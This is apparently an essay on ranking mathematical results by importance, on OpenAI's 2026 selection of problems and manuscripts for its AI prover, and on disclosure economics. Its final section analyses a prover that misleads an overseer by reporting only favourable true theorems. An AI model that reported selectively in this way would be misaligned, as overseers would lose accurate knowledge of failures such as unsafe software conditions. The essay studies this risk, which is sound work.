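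Gangloff found no differences in taste between areas of mathematics, though Gowers's two cultures would lead one to expect some. Weights fitted separately for each area of Mathlib predicted the choices made in that area slightly worse than weights fitted on all areas together, partly because each area has fewer theorems to learn from. The same held for about 30 subject categories on the preprint server arXiv. But the finding covers only tastes that his features can measure. An algebraist might prize a classification and a probabilist a sharp estimate, but no feature records whether a theorem is either, and his percentiles remove differences of scale between areas.

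Authors differ in which theorems they put in their introductions. Gangloff took the 500 most prolific authors in his sample, split each author's papers into two halves, and estimated from each half how the author's weights differed from the common ones. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.01 for halves from two different authors and 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same category. Personal taste is therefore stable, but its effect is small. Accounting for it improved the AUROC on an author's other papers by about 0.008.

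### Papers, other libraries and later choices

Mathlib's contributors share training and conventions, so Gangloff repeated the study outside Mathlib. He extracted about 384,000 results from 20,144 papers posted between 2010 and 2018 and tried to predict which ones the authors had stated in their introductions. He compared each result only with others from the same paper. Features of the statement alone did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.529. Features of the proof reached 0.626 and the judge 0.669.

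Gangloff gives two reasons for the drop. An informal proof leaves out most of the earlier results it relies on, so he could not compute some of the best features. The task is also harder, because a paper's main theorem is compared with other theorems and propositions its authors thought worth stating, while in Mathlib an important theorem is compared with thousands of minor lemmas. The second reason also applies to the overseer if her prover returns 1,000 substantial theorems and few small lemmas, and her score may then work about as well as it did on papers. Under the normal model, an AUROC of 0.669 puts about three of the 20 important results on her reading list.

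Gangloff tested the shared weights from Mathlib on two other formal libraries, and they worked better for some kinds of choice than for others. The libraries were Metamath, which uses a very small logic, and HOL Light, an older system that Thomas Hales's team used in their formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. Gangloff used the weights for five features that all three libraries have, without refitting them. They predicted which Metamath theorems are on the list of 100 famous ones almost as well as weights fitted on Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). In both libraries, they predicted which results bear a person's name slightly better than weights fitted on that library did.

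They failed on results with other kinds of name. In Metamath these are mostly elementary laws, such as the commutative law, and the AUROC was 0.416, worse than random. A rule that favours long, deep proofs will naturally rank elementary laws low. But people do single out these laws, and the compression formula in the previous section gave commutativity a higher value than Fermat's Last Theorem. A score fitted mainly on landmark theorems therefore misses the kind of importance that elementary laws have.

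All these choices were already on record when Gangloff fitted his weights, so the features might reflect a theorem's later reputation. He therefore used Mathlib's history to train the model on the curated lists as they stood at four dates between January 2024 and July 2025, and checked which theorems the curators added afterwards. The model's AUROC was 0.80 to 0.85 and the judge's was 0.85 to 0.89, but the additions were mostly classical results, such as Roth's theorem on three evenly spaced numbers. The test shows that a program can predict which textbook results curators will add, which is easier than predicting where research will go.

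Citations are closer to that. Gangloff searched later papers for references to a specific result, such as "Theorem 3.2 of [12]", and found 4,244 papers with both cited and uncited results. The features predicted which results later authors would cite with an AUROC of 0.569, the judge with 0.591, and the two together with 0.601. The authors' own judgment was the best predictor, with an AUROC of 0.625 based only on whether they had called the result a theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma, and whether it appeared in the introduction. These figures are all low. Some of the errors come from the data, since Gangloff had to guess how each paper numbered its results, but the low figures may also reflect how hard it is to tell what other people will need.

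Finally, he checked whether the judge did well only because it had read the papers during training. He collected 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the release of all the language models in the study. Both the judge and the features did better on these than on the older papers, probably because he had more complete source files. Memory of the papers therefore does not explain the judge's results.

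### Close variants and new definitions

An overseer's 1,000 results could include dozens of variants of the same theorem, so she needs a score that picks out the version worth keeping. Gangloff tested whether scores can do this on 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out. A language model wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalizations and trivial variants of each, and he kept those that an automatic prover could prove. The typical group had six candidates, and a random choice would pick the original 21% of the time.

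The features at first picked it 55% of the time, compared with the judge's 34%. But almost all of this success came from features that measure how improbable a statement is given the text before it in its file. People write that text to lead up to the theorem they have decided to include, so it reveals their choice. A prover's new output has no such text. When Gangloff removed these features, the success rate fell to 33%.

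Even the remaining gain was probably an artefact. He also removed the features that count a statement's arguments, which reveal how a variant was made, then fitted the weights on three kinds of variant and tested them on the fourth. The original scored higher than a weaker version or a generalization in 55% or 56% of pairs, little better than chance, and higher than a special case in only 16%. A score with these weights would usually rank the n = 5 case of Fermat's Last Theorem above the theorem itself. The features can distinguish a main theorem from an ordinary lemma in the same file, but they can't identify which form of the theorem to keep.

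It was also hard to predict which definitions Mathlib's documentation marks as main ones (2,735 of 43,306). The features available at the start gave an AUROC of 0.609, the judge 0.549, and weights learned from theorems 0.522. For definitions, unlike theorems, later use was the best predictor, at 0.677. Gangloff also tried to predict which definitions from July 2024 would be used most in the current version of the library. Once he accounted for how much each definition was used in 2024, its form did not improve the prediction.

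Poincaré's view of definitions would explain this, because when someone proposes a definition, most of the arguments it will shorten do not exist yet. Gangloff suggests that an AI system could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by the results it leads to. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide how long to wait before judging it.

### Ratings and citation networks

Gangloff inferred preferences from choices that people made for their own purposes, but other researchers have asked people directly. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, recruited 63 people online and asked each to rate the interest and difficulty of ten problems from 0 to 100. The problems came from American school competitions or were variants of them. Twelve language models rated the same problems 20 times each.

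The models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in the average human ratings. When the researchers split the people into two random halves, one half accounted for 72% of the variation in the other, so the best models predicted the human averages about as well as one half of the people predicted the other. But the models' ratings varied much less than people's. Only Mistral 7B, a small model, came close to the human spread, while GPT-5 and o3 were among the furthest from it. A group of four models came about as close to it as another group of people would, which is a reason to use several judges.

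The reasoning models also rated interest and difficulty almost the same, with a squared correlation of 0.9 or more between the two, compared with an average of 0.47 for people, so an overseer who asks such a model for interesting theorems may mostly get hard ones.

Mishra and colleagues also surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The contestants most often said they found a problem interesting because its statement was simple and elegant, its solution needed no sophisticated techniques, or its solution was elegant. Gangloff's weights favour nearly the opposite, long proofs that rest on many earlier results. The contestants were judging puzzles they might solve themselves, while Mathlib's contributors were deciding which parts of a library to put forward. So a score fitted to one group's choices could predict the other's poorly.

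For research-level geometry, Gangloff cites a 2026 survey in which Quaresma and Graziani asked experts what makes a theorem interesting. The answers fell into six groups: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or teaching value. Several of these have no counterpart among his features. The feature that seems to correspond to surprise measures only how improbable a theorem's wording is, and its weight is negative, so theorems with unusual wording score lower. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experts, because a theorem with familiar wording can state a very surprising fact.

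A third approach uses the citation network. Bérczi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Connected Theorems*, linked 1.88 million theorems to the papers, authors and fields they came from, and to 6,700 conjectures. They adapted PageRank so that influence flows between all of these levels. In the settings they report, the theorems that cite a given theorem carry 80% of the weight in its score, and its paper carries 10%. The rest depends on whether speakers at the International Congress of Mathematicians cited it and whether it bears on a conjecture. A citation from an unrelated author counts 20 times as much as one from within the same paper.

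A paper's score depends partly on its authors' influence and on whether it appeared in one of 20 leading journals. The score therefore reflects reputation, which Gangloff's features leave out. A theorem that a prover produced yesterday has no citations and may have no paper, journal or influential author, so its score would be close to zero even if the result were great. Bérczi and colleagues present their method as a complement to expert assessment and used it mainly to compare fields. They had not yet tested how much the rankings depend on the chosen weights.

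### Results unlike any in the record

Past choices may help in judging a theorem unlike any that mathematicians have judged before, though it is unclear how far. Gangloff's features do not mention any topic, so they apply to a new area as easily as to an old one. Weights that he fitted on papers from 2010 to 2018 predicted authors' choices in 2025 and 2026 about as well as weights fitted on the recent papers. But both sets of papers were written by people who had learned mathematics in much the same tradition. Gangloff says that his evaluators are all humans doing mathematics today, and that he can measure only how far their agreement extends.

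A prover's theorems may differ from Mathlib's in ways that directly affect the features. Asher and Pellegrino found that AI-written proofs tend to be longer, so a score that rewards long proofs would tend to favour them for their style in a list that also included Mathlib's theorems. An overseer could avoid this by ranking the prover's theorems only against one another, but she still wouldn't know whether a long proof reflects depth, as it often does in Mathlib, or a clumsy search.

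Mishra and colleagues have the most direct evidence about judging machine-made mathematics. Three models wrote 90 competition problems, the researchers discarded the invalid ones, and 30 new participants rated the rest without knowing where they came from. The participants found many of them interesting. But the models that had agreed best with people about human-written problems did not agree best about these. The highest correlation between a model's judgments and the human ratings was only 0.34, which could be due to chance. The texts of the machine-written problems also differed systematically from those of the human-written ones. These are small studies of school-level problems with models from 2025, so the figure may not carry over to research. If something similar happens there, a model tested only on human theorems could be an unreliable judge of a prover's theorems.

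The hardest case is a theorem that connects two areas for the first time, as Thurston's conjecture connected topology with hyperbolic geometry. Mathematicians often value such links highly, so Gangloff added a measure of how far apart a theorem's areas are, based on how rarely they are combined in Mathlib or in papers. It did not improve his predictions, but he calculated the distances from the current record, in which two areas look close if people have already followed up the first connection between them. To test first connections properly, he would need to know when each one was made.

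## How problems for AI provers were chosen in 2026

Gangloff's features rank theorems that already exist. Problem selection covers choosing which questions to give a prover and deciding which of its answers to publish. OpenAI made both choices for the 722 manuscripts it released on 6 October 2026, at the time the largest public collection of research mathematics written by an AI system.

### From 4,000 problems to 722 manuscripts

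OpenAI began training an unreleased model on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to it and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families, according to figures from the online repository reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so the number of manuscripts is not the number of solved problems.

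OpenAI says it expanded its tests of AI provers after its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. The problems therefore served to test the models, and a problem can be a good test even if nobody needs its answer.

OpenAI also decided how much effort the model should put in. Most results followed one fixed procedure and used computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt. thezvi (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes a line of the prompt telling the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open".

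Two of the best-known results, one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and the other proving a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry, did not follow the fixed procedure. People also edited the zeta function paper for readability. OpenAI apparently put more work into the problems it expected others to notice, so the collection does not show what equal effort on every problem would have produced.

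Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives three hours as the average for each selected result, which leaves out the time the model spent on problems that produced no selected result. If it spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each published family.

OpenAI's staff then picked the results that seemed especially significant to them and grouped these into families, according to Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also describes the manuscripts as those the company judged significant enough to publish.

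Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give the model's success rate, because one family may settle several problems, and a problem outside the 372 families may be one that the model failed to solve, one for which it wrote a flawed proof, or one that it solved correctly but the staff thought minor. An overseer would want to know how many problems fall into each group. If the model solved 2,000 problems and the staff set most of them aside, then proving is no longer the difficult part, and the staff's judgment of significance determined nearly everything that outsiders saw.

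OpenAI had Lean formalizations for only part of the collection, and news reports differ on how much. Free Press Journal writes of "many" proofs and IBTimes Australia of "some". Techno-Science gives about 42% of the main results, which would be around 156 if each family has one main result. OpenAI planned to add more formalizations and warned that some of the unformalized results could have problems. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts after somebody found a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen others. thezvi notes that the three came from a group without Lean proofs.

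OpenAI had given less information about its August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented ten results as a selection. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not revealed how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. The October figure of 4,000 at least shows that there were many attempts.

In another respect the August release was easier to check, because experts could test OpenAI's claim that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Nobody can test in the same way whether a result "seemed especially significant" to an employee. Scientific American reported that experts who tested OpenAI's claim thought two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without citing them properly.

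### Why solved problems are a skewed sample

A company that wants to test a prover on thousands of problems tends to choose ones that are already listed somewhere, can be stated in a few lines, and have a definite answer. If it also wants people to notice the result, it will add famous ones. These traits do not make a problem unimportant, but many important questions lack them.

Problems are easier to choose when someone has already listed them, as with those of Paul Erdős. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes his problems as something of a central benchmark for mathematical ability in AI. Most mathematicians' questions are scattered through papers and conversations, but a company can find Erdős's on Bloom's site, which had 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, when Epoch AI wrote about it. A test built on the list will contain a lot of number theory and combinatorics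 because Erdős worked on those subjects, and Bloom did not choose whom to catalogue by considering what each field of mathematics needs most.

Fame and rivalry influenced the choice of the Navier–Stokes problem, for example. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had found a flow that breaks down. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* explains that in this flow a vortex intensifies until a singularity forms after a finite time.

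This effort was much larger than the three-hour procedure. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that thousands of agents worked in parallel for 88 hours, and that the Lean formalization took another 17. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it set its model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, and that the computing cost millions of dollars.

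A few hours earlier, the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had published results on similar equations, obtained with the help of AI. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI turned to the problem after hearing about his research and copied an unusual method that had taken the pair months to work out. OpenAI denied having had any access to their work. The Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" solved and said that people still had to examine the proof. Navier–Stokes was undoubtedly an important problem, but by OpenAI's own account, it tried the problem in September 2026 more because of a competitor than because of an interest in fluids.

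Choosing problems with short statements causes a subtler bias. Thurston's conjecture about three-dimensional spaces can now serve as an excellent test question, but finding the right statement was a large part of his achievement, and a prover given the finished conjecture skips that step. Mathematicians also have questions with no precise form yet, such as what the right definition of some object would be, and a system that needs a claim to prove or refute can't take these as input.

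Suppose a field has 100 open questions, 40 of which have been stated precisely. Ten of the 100 matter most, and two of those ten are among the 40. A company gives all 40 to its prover, which solves ten, including the two important ones. The company can truthfully report that it solved a quarter of the problems it tried and every important problem among them. But it never tried the other eight important questions, so publishing its 30 failures would not reveal that gap.

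In February 2026 eleven mathematicians chose ten unpublished lemmas, from the kind of research they do themselves, for a challenge called First Proof. A lemma is a smaller result used to prove a larger one, and few lemmas become famous or appear on a list of problems. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, publicly available systems confidently produced proofs of all ten, and two survived expert review. OpenAI spent a week on the challenge with unreleased models and believed that at least six of its proofs were probably correct, though mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of them.

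These lemmas are probably closer to what working mathematicians need from a prover, but they are also a filtered sample. To grade the attempts, the organizers had to know the answers, so they could only use questions that people had already settled.

### How people ranked the results

Once the October collection was public, outsiders tried to work out which parts mattered. The most widely repeated figure, which thezvi takes from a ranking called Proof of Atlas, is that the collection solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in all of mathematics. If the ranking is reasonable, this is an extraordinary result. But anyone who draws up a top 500 works from problems people already know by name, so the ranking has the same bias towards famous questions as the collection, and it leaves out answers to questions nobody had thought to rank.

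Others used language models as judges. thezvi quotes a user, Will Depue, who had GPT-6 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rank all mathematical discoveries of the previous three years. He reported that 81% of the discoveries came from that day's release. In Fable 5.1's top 100, the share was 59%. The 22-point gap leaves a lot of room for doubt about both figures. The judges also had to rate theorems that were only hours old, for which knowledge of established mathematics helps least.

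The mathematicians who reacted first mostly spoke about their own fields. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University singled out the result on the zeta function and wrote that a human would have won an instant Fields Medal for it. The Riemann Hypothesis implies that the function has no zeros with real part greater than 1/2. Earlier theorems excluded zeros only from a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows, while the new paper claims that there are none with real part greater than 7/8.

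His judgment was reasonable in October, but in November Alpöge proved the full Riemann Hypothesis. The weaker theorem, a result worth a Fields Medal, had become a corollary within seven weeks, although the ideas in its proof may still be useful.

Steven Strogatz, an applied mathematician, chose the result on matrix multiplication. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers. The best known methods had brought the exponent down to roughly 2.37, and the new paper claims 2.25. For n = 10,000, this would reduce 10¹² steps to 10⁹, ignoring the extra work the new method adds. That extra work is so large that nobody has found a case in which the method is faster, so a theorist and an engineer would rank the result very differently.

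Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote about the claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her. Isaac Kim, who works on quantum information, listed five results from his field and said there were too many to choose from.

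These reactions are good evidence of how important the individual statements are, since an expert can recognise an important claim before checking its proof. They are weak evidence about the collection as a whole, because people tend to post about the results that excite them and skip the less interesting families.

Buzzard read more closely, comparing the Lean code for Lech's conjecture with the paper, but this is slow. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* also quotes MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat the claim that one agent solved each problem from one prompt as unverified until outsiders can use the model and replicate the results.

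### The Fields medallists' letter

The argument over which problems the companies chose had begun before the release. On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners issued a joint declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao published on his blog. They mainly argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight. They think companies harm mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark.

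According to the medallists, famous problems used to serve as landmarks by which mathematicians could measure how well they understood a subject. Anyone who solved one had almost certainly found a new idea, which others then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn it from a textbook. The number of solved problems was therefore a fairly good proxy for the number of new ideas.

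A prover can break this connection. It may well find a new idea, but if a company rushes to announce the solution, nobody has isolated the idea or connected it with earlier work. The medallists fear that the mass production of "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground". They also warn of plagiarism, since the systems build on a large body of human work. They point out that mathematicians often give students a problem mainly to develop their skills, and a prover's answer does not help with that. Goodhart's law applies to solved problems here, as it does to scores.

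The signatories do not oppose AI as such. They think it could deepen and speed up genuine study, but that the outcome depends largely on who controls it. One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compares a machine's solution to being airdropped onto the summit of Mount Everest instead of climbing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. The article is sceptical of the letter, which it likens to past fears about ball-point pens and calculators, and says it is hard to argue that extra knowledge leaves humanity worse off.

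### Three replies

Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the letter but did not sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, begins with a story that supports it. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started with cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

```
1    8    27    64    125
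  7    19    37    61
    12    18    24
       6     6
```

The second row of differences rises in equal steps, so the third is constant. He found by experiment that the differences of the nth powers always end in a constant row of n!, here 3! = 6. This didn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but when teachers later introduced him to difference sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

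He disagrees about what mathematicians want. He thinks the two cultures in his 2000 essay are the ends of a spectrum and that having both has been good for mathematics. He worries that the letter tells a large group of mathematicians, including him, that they have the wrong temperament.

Gowers discloses that he has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group and has had early access to some of its models, but that the company has never paid him. He also runs a research group that hoped to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it, and he admits that the success of language models has removed one of the group's main motivations.

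I think his point corrects the letter's description of mathematicians more than it answers the letter's complaint. Someone who does mathematics for the pleasure of solving problems has at least as much to lose when a company solves the famous ones first. His own story is about what a person gains from a failed attempt.

The other two replies appeared together in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Geometric constructions gave way to symbolic calculation, followed later by numerical algorithms and computer proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, but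 mathematicians use the result anyway. They routinely rely on theorems they have not fully understood, so Nguyen sees a verified machine proof as one more tool of the same kind.

He adds that interpreting a machine's output may take a village of mathematicians, and that this could be useful because it would force them to confront "what is actually worth understanding". He calls understanding a luxury in some sense, since the world is full of things we don't fully understand. If a celebrated problem turns out to be easy for a machine, he counts that as a discovery about the problem. He compares this to measuring longitude, once a great scientific challenge, which satellites have made trivial without anyone mourning the loss.

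The comparison works for people who need only the answer, such as a navigator who wants to know where the ship is, or the programmer who needed large primes and wanted to know roughly how long her search would take. It works less well for a problem that people chose because they expected to learn something by solving it. Mathematicians use their understanding of old results to decide what to ask next, whereas sailors could decide where to sail without understanding how a satellite fixed their position.

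M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, criticizes the letter on different grounds. He thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google obviously have commercial goals, and that complaining about them makes mathematicians look naive, particularly since Tao and others had spent years encouraging colleagues to work with AI. He agrees completely that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities judge postdocs by their publication lists, departments count papers and citations, and journals compete for results.

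In his view it would be strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thinks 25 Fields medallists had a chance to push for different rewards and wasted it. He also doubts that AI will stop at becoming extremely good at proving theorems.

Doğan's argument explains much of how problems were chosen. A company that wants to impress mathematicians will solve the problems for which mathematicians give each other credit, and Thurston complained in 1994 that the credit goes to theorems. Peter Woit of Columbia University draws a harsher conclusion in *Slopocalypse* (2026). He argues that if OpenAI had wanted to improve its product, it could have learned more from a modest number of problems. He thinks it ran 4,000 to exploit a weakness in the system of rewards and take as much of the credit as possible. Woit is guessing at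 motives, and OpenAI's stated reason, that its benchmarks had become too easy, could also be true.

Some mathematicians have since taken up Doğan's point. On 22 and 23 October, 32 people from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that the relative merits of different kinds of scholarly work are changing rapidly and that academic incentives must change accordingly. It recommends that departments change hiring and reviews first, that journals and repositories make room for exposition and databases, and that institutions credit people who take part in large collaborations. It also recommends that humans shape the future direction of mathematics. It is too early to tell whether departments will act on these recommendations.

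### Who sets the agenda

The worry about companies choosing the questions is older than the letter. After a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, 16 researchers spent eight months drafting the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. According to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, they are concerned about unreliable proofs and missing citations. They also warn that as technology companies become more involved, questions that suit AI may take priority over others. They consider this a threat to the autonomy of mathematics at a time when university budgets are under pressure and researchers have more reason to work with companies.

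Silicon Reckoner's *"There's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* reports more than 2,400 signatories and Rodrigo Ochigame's reply to the charge that they are protecting an outdated profession. He said that mathematics is a form of cultural expression with an ancient history, and that he did not expect any technology to make it obsolete.

The October release supports only part of the warning. OpenAI clearly chose problems to suit its own purposes. The drafters' larger fear is that mathematicians will respond by changing what they work on, for example by moving to fields where provers do well. Evidence for that would have to come from grants, hiring and the topics of new papers, which take years to change.

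After the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external board. They instead set up an independent nine-member group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI offers advice to any AI company but has no power over what the companies do. Martin Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that the members take no money and have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public, apart from a duty of confidentiality. Hairer signed the medallists' letter, but Gowers, another member, did not.

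The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing its results. Woit and Mediafax describe several of its recommendations, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* gives others. Set beside the release, they look like this:

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Published the results of such a test and planned further ones |
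| Publish results promptly | Published 15 days after announcing that it had more than 100 |
| Disclose the model | Called it an internal frontier model and gave no name |
| Disclose the prompts | Did not release the prompts it used, though part of the wording is known |
| Disclose the computing time | Gave an average but no figures for individual problems |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Had formalized about 42% of the main results soon after the release |
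| Avoid turning results into marketing | Chief executive Sam Altman announced "a new era of discovery" |

OpenAI said that it had drawn on the group's advice, while Woit wrote that it had ignored the recommendations completely. OpenAI followed the advice in part. It published quickly, counted its attempts and formalized a large share of the work, but it withheld details outsiders would need to reproduce its results. This release is a poor test of whether OpenAI followed the first recommendation, because the group had published its advice only about a week earlier, when the model had already solved many of the problems. OpenAI's plan to keep testing its most advanced models on mathematics is stronger evidence against it.

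The number of problems attempted is the most useful figure for judging the selection, but a list of them would be much better. A number theorist could use the list to see which questions in her field the model had failed to answer and which it had never been given. She could also check whether she agreed with the staff about which solved problems were minor.

AGMAI did not judge OpenAI's conduct. It stated that its involvement did not validate the results, that publication was a first step towards human understanding, and that the mathematical community would have to assess how well OpenAI had followed its advice. Woit found this last remark baffling, because AGMAI's nine members are the people best placed to make that assessment. They may have held back because AGMAI has no power over the companies and depends on their willingness to keep talking to it.

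OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major results by AI systems. These could help with the backlog, but they would also give the company a say in which results get attention. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) mentions a different arrangement at Meta, whose Muse Spark model helped mathematicians co-author six papers that solved five open problems. The mathematicians used an ordinary chat window, so other researchers could try the same on their own questions.

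### Are people posing fewer open questions?

If a company can answer any published question and announce the result within hours, mathematicians have a reason to keep their best questions to themselves. A supervisor might not want to publish a problem she has set aside for a doctoral student. Buckmaster's accusation gives mathematicians another reason, because those who believe it will take more care over whom they tell about their work. Silicon Reckoner quotes a description of the worst case, in which rival companies' agents quickly complete any open project and people can no longer contribute to collective ones.

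The evidence that this has already reduced the number of public questions is weak. The passage in Silicon Reckoner describes a fear about the future, and Buckmaster's case is a single dispute in which OpenAI denies the central claim. First Proof's organizers kept their ten problems unpublished only so that the models could not have seen the answers, and they released the problems as soon as the test began.

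Researchers could measure the effect by counting the conjectures and open problems in new papers, field by field, before and after the summer of 2026. A real decline would be hard to interpret at first, since mathematicians would have withheld some questions and provers would have answered others before the papers came out.

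## How a selection of true statements can mislead

Suppose the software that controls a chemical plant must handle ten operating conditions, such as start-up, a power cut and a blocked valve. It is safe in seven of them and unsafe in three. An overseer asks a prover about the software and receives seven theorems, one for each safe condition. Lean accepts all seven, and every formal statement is faithful.

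An overseer who knows that there are ten conditions counts the theorems and asks about the other three, but one who doesn't know sees seven successes and no failures. If she began with no idea what share of the conditions was safe and treats the seven as a random sample, a standard formula puts the chance that the next condition is safe at (7 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 89%, even though the three she hasn't heard about are all unsafe.

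She misjudged how the theorems were selected. Seven good results are strong evidence about the rest if they were drawn at random, but if the prover reports only good results, they show only that there are at least seven.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists call this situation verifiable disclosure. An informed sender can withhold facts but cannot state false ones, and an uninformed receiver acts on what the sender discloses. Audited accounts are a common example. Machine-checked theorems fit even better, because anyone can rerun the checker.

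In 1981 two economists showed that a sender who can withhold facts but not lie may be unable to hide anything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may not lie, and buyers know that he knows how many apples are in each box. If he says that a box holds at least six, they should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box he says nothing about is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number.

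In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, the Stanford accounting scholar Kevin Smith supposes that students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and that at first only students with 3.8 or more reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing their grades too. Once they do, the average of the silent students falls to 2.45, which leads another group to reveal theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues down to 2.0.

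Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result without the step-by-step argument. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one. He never has to accept less than his full data would earn him, because he can always reveal everything. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so the average price across all possible products matches their average quality. If no salesman gets less than his full data would earn him and the average is exactly right, none can get more by concealing data.

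If the plant's overseer knows that there are ten conditions, that the prover has settled all ten, and that it tends to report good news, she should treat the three conditions with no reported theorem as failures.

The argument needs all of those assumptions. Milgrom points out that his buyer can verify both the product data and a claim like "I have reported everything I know." A proof checker can confirm that the software is safe during start-up, but it can't verify the second kind of claim because it has no record of what else the prover found.

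A cost of disclosure can also prevent unravelling, but according to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), only if some senders would be worse off paying to disclose than revealing the worst possible news for free. The equivalent for a prover might be the computing time needed to turn a suspected fault into a complete proof.

Finally, the receiver needs time to take everything in. Milgrom studied a buyer who can take in only some of the data and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable data. Suppose a product has five test scores, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the buyer can take in two. The salesman reports 8 and 9. The buyer correctly concludes that the other three are no higher than 8, but she can't distinguish this product from one that scored 1, 1, 1, 8 and 9. An overseer who can read only 50 of 1,000 theorems has the same problem.

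When unravelling fails, the outcome is hard to predict. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) explains that such models typically have many equilibria, because the outcome depends on how the receiver would interpret messages that nobody sends. Two rational overseers could therefore interpret the same gap in a prover's report differently.

### A sender who may have nothing to report

Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but investors often cannot tell whether a company manager has a forecast. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In his model, as Smith presents it, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them.

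Suppose the value of a company is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the manager learns it half the time. An informed manager discloses the value if it is above some threshold T and stays silent otherwise. Investors who hear nothing have to average over two possibilities:

- With probability 1/2 the manager knows nothing, and the value is 1/2 on average.
- With probability T/2 the manager knows that the value is below T, and it is T/2 on average.

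Their estimate after silence is therefore

```
(1/2 × 1/2 + T/2 × T/2) / (1/2 + T/2) = (1 + T²) / (2(1 + T))
```

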